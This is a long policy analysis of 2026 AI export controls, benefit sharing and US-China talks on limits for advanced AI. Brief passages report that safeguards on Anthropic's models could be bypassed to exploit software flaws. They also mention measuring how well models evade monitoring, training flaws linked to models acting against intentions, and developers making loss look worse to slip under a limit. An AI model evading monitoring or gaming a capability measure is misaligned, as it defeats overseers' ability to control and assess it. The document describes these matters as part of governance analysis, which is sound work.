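A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. When the diffusion rule came out, the researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company could build a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere and use it remotely. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS 2026) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

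Under the US rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other arms-embargoed countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

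The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on to China. There is some evidence that this happens in Malaysia. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the requirement for these five countries if the seller reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption makes sense if American owners are less likely to divert chips, but it also shifts ownership towards American companies in countries trying to build their own industry. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica but got no exemption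 for it.

The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its category for AI model weights, the numbers a developer needs to run a model. By then, the US government had shown that it could restrict models without that category.

### Access to models

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

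Two weeks later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models but reserved the right to reimpose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

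The order stretched export law, because the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published the order's text. Foreign customers therefore could not tell what would protect them from another order.

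In July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Milder draft rules followed on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover running restricted models on servers abroad but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that developers have already released openly would be exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists outright bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

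*China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that six days after the draft, a social media account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Beijing apparently wants Chinese models to spread, but wants a say in which ones leave the country.

Washington's order in June stopped foreigners from using a model that never left American servers, while Beijing's draft would control transfers of the technology itself but not remote use. Foreign customers of a Chinese online service would keep their access under the draft, but Beijing could later order the provider to cut them off.

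### Security or a lead

American officials say they restrict chips and models for security. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that foreign companies should not be able to get around its controls by renting chips in a third country. It says it otherwise wants the world to adopt American technology. China's government has long accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry and keep America's lead.

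Both descriptions contain some truth. BIS's statement of purpose includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", and some American supporters of controls regard a lead as a form of security. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a close race would push democracies to cut corners on safety, so a clear lead would leave more time for oversight.

Allowing H200 sales for a quarter of the revenue is hard to explain if the chips pose a serious military danger, because the payment does not reduce that danger. The order to Anthropic is hard to explain as an attempt to keep a lead, because it took two of the best American models away from paying customers everywhere. China now makes the security argument for its own technology too. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the October draft as routine and not directed at any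 specific country, while Beijing also says it wants to prevent misuse of tools that can write malicious software.

A government's reason for restricting chips affects what it will accept in negotiations. A government that wants to stay ahead can trade part of its lead for something it values more, but one that believes the chips would help an enemy's army may refuse any offer, leaving the two sides deadlocked.

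### How controls change the bargaining

A hypothetical example shows what controls can do. Powers A and B can share 100 units of compute a year if A sells chips and B sells the rare earths that chipmakers need. Without an agreement, they stop trading, and A gets 60 units while B, whose own chips are worse, gets 10. They are considering an 80/20 split and a 70/30 split, with A getting the larger share in each. Both prefer either split to no agreement, but A wants 80/20 and B wants 70/30.

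Each side loses 10 units a year by holding out rather than accepting the split it likes less, and would gain 10 units a year if the other gave in. With a discount rate of 0.1, Fearon's model gives a mean delay of five years. The table shows what happens when B's position without an agreement changes. The first number in each pair is A's.

| | Units without an agreement | Gains from 80/20 | Gains from 70/30 | Mean delay |
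|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60, 10 | 20, 10 | 10, 20 | 5 years |
| A tightens its controls | 60, 5 | 20, 15 | 10, 25 | 4 years |
| B builds substitutes | 60, 15 | 20, 5 | 10, 15 | 6.7 years |
| B builds better substitutes | 60, 25 | 20, −5 | 10, 5 | B accepts only 70/30 |

Tighter controls make B worse off without an agreement, which shortens the dispute as long as A keeps asking for the same split. But A may be tempted to ask for more, since B would now be better off with 10 units than with none of A's chips. If A demands 90/10 instead of 80/20, the two sides have twice as much to fight over, and the mean delay rises to more than 13 years.

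A state denied chips can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on its rare earths. Within weeks it suspended them for a year, while the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Each government gave up a restriction that hurt the other more than it helped itself. Governments can therefore offer to lift controls as a concession, but this also gives them a reason to impose controls they intend to trade away.

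The chips in Hong Kong show how a concession can lose its value. Washington offered China access to H200s, which would have substantially increased its compute, but Beijing accepted only a little of the offer. China may be protecting demand for chips from Huawei, its main domestic supplier, or it may fear that its companies will come to rely on sales that Washington has already stopped once. Either way, the United States cannot expect much in return for H200s.

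Substitutes for restricted chips have developed slowly. Critics of controls often argue that they push the excluded side to build substitutes and so become useless, as in the lower half of the table, but controls on chipmaking equipment and memory restrict the substitutes too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, so the forecast could prove wrong, but broad American controls still give the United States strong leverage after four years.

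Models are easier to replace than chips. Chinese developers already offer cheaper, increasingly capable models, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever its developer's government decides. An order like the one to Anthropic also affects far more countries than the chip controls on China do. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

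Europeans could try to protect themselves by hosting more compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare host countries' possible influence with that of oil exporters, and suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could be enough to do real harm if its host could credibly threaten to take it offline. That threat would be more convincing from a country that could run the data centres without American help. Otherwise the host would lose the use of its own chips along with everyone else.

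## Benefit sharing as payment for agreement

A state that controls chips and models can withhold them from other states, but it can also offer them in return for accepting its rules. Game theorists call such an offer a side payment. In AI governance, the usual term is benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines that term more broadly, as any effort to widen international access to the gains from AI. Many supporters of benefit sharing care mainly about poverty or national independence and do not want to attach conditions.

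### How a payment can end a dispute

In the battle of the sexes, if the winner pays the loser 0.5, each power ends up with 1.5, instead of 2 for the winner and 1 for the loser. If A and B agree on the payment before they choose a standard, neither has a reason to hold out for its own, and they could choose by tossing a coin.

Smaller payments also shorten the delay before agreement. In the 90/10 dispute from Fearon's model, a promise that the winner will pay the loser 0.3 a year leaves the two sides arguing over a 60/40 split. At a discount rate of 0.1, the mean delay falls from 6.7 years to 1.1.

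Sharing benefits in exchange for agreement works only if the benefit is worth roughly as much to the recipient as it costs the payer. If A sends B chips that cost A 0.5, but B lacks the electricity and engineers to run them, B may gain only 0.2. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, whereas compute, data and skilled staff are of limited use without one another.

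B must also believe that A will pay. Once B has rebuilt its laboratories around A's standard, it gets 1 by keeping the standard and 0 by leaving, so B would stay even if A stopped paying. B should therefore ask for the money first. A can safely agree if the dispute is only over standards, because B gains nothing by taking the money and then using a different standard from A. But if the agreement limits which models B may build, B could take the money and cheat. A would then rather pay in instalments, and B would have to trust A to keep paying.

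Finally, A needs to know roughly how much B would lose by accepting its standard. Suppose A makes one final offer and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its standard is worth 1 to B and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −1. A payment of 1 would bring B in either way and leave A with 1. Paying nothing gives A a 60 percent chance of keeping the full 2, or 1.2 on average, so A offers nothing. In the other 40 percent of cases they reach no agreement, although any payment between 1 and 2 would have left both better off. B cannot solve this by telling A that its losses are large, because it would say so in either case. Costs that an outsider can check, such as the price of a new certificate, are easier to compensate than a loss of influence.

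### What the main proposals would exchange

The proposals closest to a side payment would give countries access to AI in return for accepting safety rules. In one version that Dennis and colleagues describe, the United States would lead an alliance whose members commit to developing AI safely and keep high-risk models away from non-members. The plan is based on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Leading AI states and their companies would supply compute or models to countries without advanced AI industries, which in return would adopt common standards and let others check their compliance.

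*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a scheme that adds a penalty for staying out. To be certified, states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified states. As in the earlier example of a growing coalition, a government that disliked the terms might still join because staying out had become worse for it.

Other proposals would create a joint institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly, using money from its members and from development programmes. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a much more demanding arrangement, in which members would build advanced AI together, share the gains and ban all other development of it.

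Under the windfall clause, an AI developer would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's economic output. A threshold of 1 percent would be more than $1 trillion a year, far above what any company has ever earned. A trust or an international body would distribute the money to people or causes around the world. Recipients would not have to do anything in return, so the clause would not give a government a reason to accept anyone's rules unless somebody added conditions.

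Dennis and colleagues also discuss an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Governments would pay at the start, and the dividends would tend to grow as AI companies became more profitable.

The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would depend on voluntary contributions from governments and companies, and developing countries would not have to accept particular safety rules to receive its help. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which UN India quotes him as calling "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". This figure is a goal, not pledged money. In July he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

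States would argue over shares even if a fund had no conditions. Dennis and colleagues ask whether shares should be equal, based on population, or larger for poorer states. If the UN divided $3 billion equally among 130 developing countries, each would get about $23 million. If it paid the same amount per person, India would get over $600 million and a country of 100,000 people about $43,000.

### What countries can get in 2026

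| Offer | Size | Who can get it | What the provider asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese training | 5,000 places over five years | Developing countries | No conditions announced |
| Chinese weather-warning system, MAZU | 30 countries | Countries that China selects or agrees with | No conditions announced |
| Chinese open-weight models | Over 10 billion downloads so far | Anyone | Compliance with the developer's licence |
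| American export packages | Depends on the sale | Partners that Washington trusts | Payment, and compliance with export and security rules |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Target of $3 billion | Developing countries | No safety conditions proposed |

Xi announced the training places and the warning system at the Shanghai conference in July, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (李, 2026). He also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of 130 developing countries.

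The open models are worth far more, but China cannot easily offer them in exchange for agreement. A government can download one without joining WAICO or accepting any Chinese standard, and can keep using it even if relations with Beijing worsen. China may still gain influence if developers abroad get used to building on its models.

Recipients have kept their options open when accepting offers. For *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) interviewed technology officials at the UN's AI summit in Geneva in July. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, yet Tanzania is developing its own AI model and wants local start-ups to be able to use either Chinese or American systems. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Both countries have joined WAICO.

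The American packages are mostly sales, which puts them on the market side of the distinction Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) draw in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* between benefits that spread through markets and those that someone deliberately shares. Washington can add cheap finance, but the amounts have been tiny in the past. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export credit agency approved nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. An American-led partnership in 2024 pledged $100 million for access and training in developing countries, one-thirtieth of the UN's target.

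Access to American technology comes closest to a side payment, because partners have to meet security conditions to get the best chips. But those conditions mainly protect the technology from China. Neither the United States nor China is offering a large benefit in return for accepting a common rule on how to test or limit AI.

### The Pandemic Agreement as a test

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) have tried to write a sharing rule for another technology that a few countries dominate. In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations, they adopted the Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025). Under its central exchange, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the vaccines, treatments and tests they make against them.

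During a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its production. It would donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need. Manufacturers would sign binding contracts with the WHO, so this promise would be firmer than any in the AI offers.

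Governments agreed on the percentage but left how the exchange would work to an annex. They missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing it. In November they committed to finishing it for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so the 20 percent rule does not yet bind anyone.

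The value of the exchange depends on details still under negotiation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September negotiators discussed which pathogens the system would cover, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases could take part. They moved closer together but did not reach consensus. Some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. Fearon's model would predict this attitude among states writing rules they expect to last, though drafting a complicated system carefully would also take time. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

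The United States left the talks after Trump began withdrawing from the WHO in January 2025. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) shows that it formally rejected the 2024 amendments to the WHO's existing health rules, although Dawn and other outlets reported that July that it had rejected the Pandemic Agreement. It is still not going to join the agreement, so it will have no duty under it to make its companies take part. If companies that make half of the world's vaccines stayed out, a 20 percent share from the others would be only 10 percent of world supply.

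Poorer countries entered these talks with pathogen samples to offer, which researchers need to develop vaccines. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that the samples give them reliable leverage, because a manufacturer can often get a pathogen or its genetic sequence elsewhere and it is hard to prove which sample went into a product. Love would instead tie the duty to share benefits to the product's approval and sale, which governments already control.

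The same reasoning applies to AI. A country would struggle to prove that its citizens' data had contributed to a model, but it can decide who may sell AI services within its borders. Few developing countries have markets large enough to bargain with alone. A group that included India, Brazil and Indonesia could ask for much more.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry that benefit sharing will spread dangerous capabilities. Someone could use a shared model to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Dennis and colleagues reply that providers can share access without handing over the model, by running it on their own servers, limiting how customers modify it and watching for misuse. Cloud companies could also check that customers do not use shared compute to train high-risk models.

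Sharing might also encourage a lagging state to compete. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 10 and taking part costs 3. A state with a 20 percent chance of winning expects 2 and stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 40 percent, it expects 4 and joins. Money is safer than technology only if the recipient does not spend it on chips for the race. A provider could make the payments conditional on staying out, which would require inspections.

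Recipients worry instead that they will come to depend on the provider. A government that runs its hospitals or tax office on a foreign model may have to accept new demands to keep access. Dennis and colleagues add that a leading state could restrict technology and later offer it back as a gift. They recommend creating mechanisms that hold providers to their commitments and supporting local skills and infrastructure. Chatham House suggests that countries pool compute, and cites an African initiative that develops models in African languages and sets prices in local currencies.

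Measures against misuse conflict with measures against dependence. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can more easily stop misuse because it can cut off access, but this also leaves customers exposed, as when an order from Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. Open models protect customers from being cut off, but a provider cannot withdraw them from someone who breaks the rules. Countries could reduce this conflict by using open models for ordinary public services and supervised access for the most dangerous capabilities.

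Promises about future gains are especially easy to break. A promise of $10 billion in ten years, with a 30 percent chance that the provider keeps it, is worth about $1.1 billion today at a discount rate of 0.1. Past promises give recipients reason to be sceptical. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues note that by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. It did so that October.

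Supporters answer that a company will give up future profits more readily while they are still hypothetical, and that a binding contract could stop it from backing out later. Shares offer better protection, since a fund that already owns them does not depend on the company remaining generous. But the share price already reflects the profits investors expect from AI, so somebody has to pay for them now.

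Benefit sharing may also be unnecessary if AI becomes cheap everywhere. A state should value an offer only for what it adds to what the state could get anyway. In early 2025 a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country, but prices for a given level of ability have fallen fast, and free models are widely available. Offers of ordinary AI access will therefore do less to secure agreement over time. Help with using AI may keep its value for longer. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel, which finds that access alone does not ensure that a country benefits. For example, many systems perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and countries also need expertise and relevant data.

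Most of these proposals would offer benefits to countries that do not build advanced AI. They could widen support for an agreement, but a deal between the United States and China would require different benefits, because training places have little value to either country and chips or frontier models would help a rival catch up. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might still share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. Competitors would have to trust that reassurance. China's reluctance to import the H200 chips it is allowed to buy suggests that even a valuable offer may fail if the seller can later withdraw it.

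## American and Chinese talks on limits for advanced AI

Neither the United States nor China can easily pay the other to accept its rules, so a deal between them would have to specify what each may build. Their officials have discussed the dangers of advanced AI since 2024. They have agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but have not agreed to limit any model, chip or training run.

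### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they published separate accounts and announced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained that China misused AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the lack of results partly to the make-up of the delegations and recommends sending senior officials together with technical experts. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

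By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the danger had become more concrete. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon do the same, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). American media reported three topics for the summit, though neither government confirmed them. According to The Wire China, they were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, including terrorists. Trump said on his way home that guardrails and H200 chips had been on the agenda, which The Next Web read as a signal about procedure rather than a policy. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that a Chinese spokesman the following week confirmed earlier remarks by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental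 dialogue on AI.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session took place in September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi visited Washington that month, both governments published almost identical texts in which they established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

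The texts use different names for the technology. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said China had agreed to it, but the Chinese text uses "AI". This is a battle-of-the-sexes game with almost nothing at stake, because anyone can translate between the two terms.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no remarks by Trump on AI but reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the further session of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

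A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese readout does not mention this either. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

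| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form of any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Objections to American restrictions | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on guardrails, and a future dialogue | A future dialogue | Officials' remarks on both sides |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel | Matching written texts |
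| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and humans in military decisions | Xi's call for coordination and human control | American remarks only |

In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global AI rules, so he may object less to an understanding with China than to one that other countries help write.

### Why a shared danger does not settle the terms

Even if the American and Chinese governments both decide that models above a certain level of ability are too dangerous to build without better safeguards, they still have to choose how to measure ability, where to set the limit and when it starts, and each choice favours someone.

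If American models score 100 on an agreed test, Chinese models score 90, and both improve by 20 points a year, China is six months behind. With a ceiling of 110, American developers would have to stop after six months, and Chinese developers would catch up after a year. With a ceiling of 130, catching up would take China two years. The United States would therefore prefer the higher ceiling and China the lower one, even if each would accept either.

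If the ceiling of 110 takes effect only after a year, American models will already have reached 120, and the two governments will have to decide what happens to those models. If American companies may keep them, the agreement makes a 10-point lead permanent. If they may not, the companies have to withdraw products that customers already use.

By contrast, if a speed limit keeps both countries from improving by more than 10 points a year, the gap stays at 10 points for as long as the limit lasts. The leader therefore has reason to prefer a speed limit, and the follower a ceiling.

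### Which side each cap would hold back

Regulators have often used training compute as a yardstick. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and that the size of a run used to roughly predict the model's abilities.

A cap on the computation used in each training run would first restrict the developers with the largest runs, who are mostly American, but it would leave much of the American advantage in place. Suppose the cap were 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 of them could complete a run of that size in about three months. China has many times that number of chips, so its developers could reach the cap. An American company with 300,000 chips could finish the same run in about ten days and then start another, so it could try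 more ideas, although it could not train a larger model.

The cap would also favour whoever gets the most from each operation. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends that regulators oversee models from 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Both figures are oversight thresholds, not caps, but they show how quickly a set level can become outdated.

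Small training runs are also harder to monitor. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong calls the disclosure bad news for proposed treaties that rely on verifying compute. A reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. But if smaller clusters can train dangerous models, inspectors will have to find and watch many more of them. In Fearon's model, states that expect a cap to fail because of this have no reason to bargain seriously over its level.

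A cap on the total number of chips would make the American lead in compute the main issue. Suppose, in line with Epoch AI's estimates, that the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, and that both would otherwise double their stock every year. An equal ceiling of 80 units would stop the United States within two months and China after three years. A freeze at today's levels would preserve the American advantage of about seven to one. The governments could settle on a ratio in between, as Britain, the United States and Japan did in 1922 when they agreed to a 5:5:3 ratio for battleships. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

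Chips also run finished models for users. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for very wide use of AI in industry, public services and daily life, so a cap on all chips could hurt China even if it built no frontier models. The two sides could instead count only the chips that developers use to improve AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of such use in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* and warn that companies may relabel their work to avoid the limit. As with the bombers in SALT I, much of the bargaining would be over what to count. Inspectors would also need to see what the chips were doing, which is more intrusive than counting them.

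A cap on measured capability would hold back the United States first, because its best models are more capable than China's. But many proposals would let developers pass a limit once they have adequate safeguards. That condition could be harder on China, because open models are one of its main strengths in AI and developers cannot withdraw an open model from people who misuse it.

| Limit | Side it would hold back most | What each side could still do |
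|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | United States, at first | Improve algorithms and run more experiments |
| Equal ceiling on chips | United States | Use its chips more efficiently |
| Freeze on chips at current levels | China, which could not close the gap | Use its chips more efficiently |
| Ceiling on measured capability | United States, until China catches up | Spread existing models more widely |
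| Safeguards above a set capability | China, if it wants to release open models | Offer models on servers it controls |

### The argument over perplexity

In late 2026 two American companies began to disagree publicly about which measure to use for limits that AI developers could adopt. Neither company was negotiating for a government.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln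 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing between four equally likely words.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) finds that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. A researcher at the evaluation group METR therefore thought it a better basis for limits than compute alone, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

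Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or completing tasks. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

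| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own training environments contributed to recent incidents.

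Kaplan would track loss alongside what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies to check the numbers. He links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research.

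This disagreement seems to be mainly about which measure works, rather than who should gain. Anthropic's position on compute does not obviously serve its own interests, since McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But a measure can favour one company over another whatever its author intended. A limit on loss is harder on a company that relies on large pretraining runs, while a limit on finished models is harder on one that gets more from reinforcement learning.

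Governments would also have reasons to disagree about how to measure loss. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the heights. An American-Chinese limit would need a common set of test texts. If most of them were in English, a model trained mainly on Chinese would tend to have a higher loss and so reach the limit later than an equally capable American model. Both governments would also have to trust whoever kept the texts secret.

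Kaplan's alternatives avoid some of these problems but raise others. Both governments would have to admit auditors to laboratories, where they would see commercial and perhaps military secrets. Amodei's waiting period would at first put little burden on Chinese developers, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

### What the two governments have managed to agree on

Some subjects involve much less conflict over terms. If a faulty AI agent from one country breaks into the other's power grid, officials there may mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation, which benefits both countries regardless of which has more chips. They may still disagree about what to report, but a generous definition of an incident would not give either a lasting lead.

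Both countries also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but they disagree about how. Tighter control of open models would hurt China more, because American companies already keep most of their best models on their own servers. In return, China might ask for access to those models or for more chips. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the talks leave out open-source policy, export controls and access to American models, and instead cover shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. That would make agreement easier but exclude some of the most effective ways to prevent misuse.

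Progress in 2026 broadly follows this division. The only results that both governments put in writing, the dialogue and the incident channel, have little effect on who leads. The governments discussed misuse by terrorists but announced no measures against it. No details of the guardrails that Trump mentioned have been published. Neither government has announced a position on what measure a cap should use or at what level to set it.

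However, the same pattern would also appear if governments found it easier to agree on talks than on restrictions on themselves. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). If he sees little danger, he has little reason to accept even a fair cap.

Military AI fits the division less well. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition". If Bessent is right, the two governments should have been able to write it down easily, yet only the American side has described it. They may have avoided a written agreement because neither could check whether a human makes the decisions in the other's weapons systems. Cyberattacks raise a similar problem. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI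 guardrails* (2026) reports that both countries are testing AI for offensive operations, possibly against each other, so each would have reason to doubt the other's promise of restraint.

The two governments have also settled a dispute in which the division of gains plainly mattered. At the September summit they agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Trade is easily measured in dollars, and the same amount each way was an obvious compromise. Equal limits on AI chips, training runs or capability would affect the two countries very differently, so they cannot reach a similar compromise until they agree on what to measure.

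## What the United States, China and the European Union lose by waiting

In Fearon's model, the delay before an agreement depends on what each side loses per year without one, how much each discounts the future, and how far apart the possible deals are. No government publishes these figures for AI, so the table gives estimates for the three powers, along with two other factors that affect a decision to wait. Every entry is an inference from policies, statements and outside analysis.

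| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
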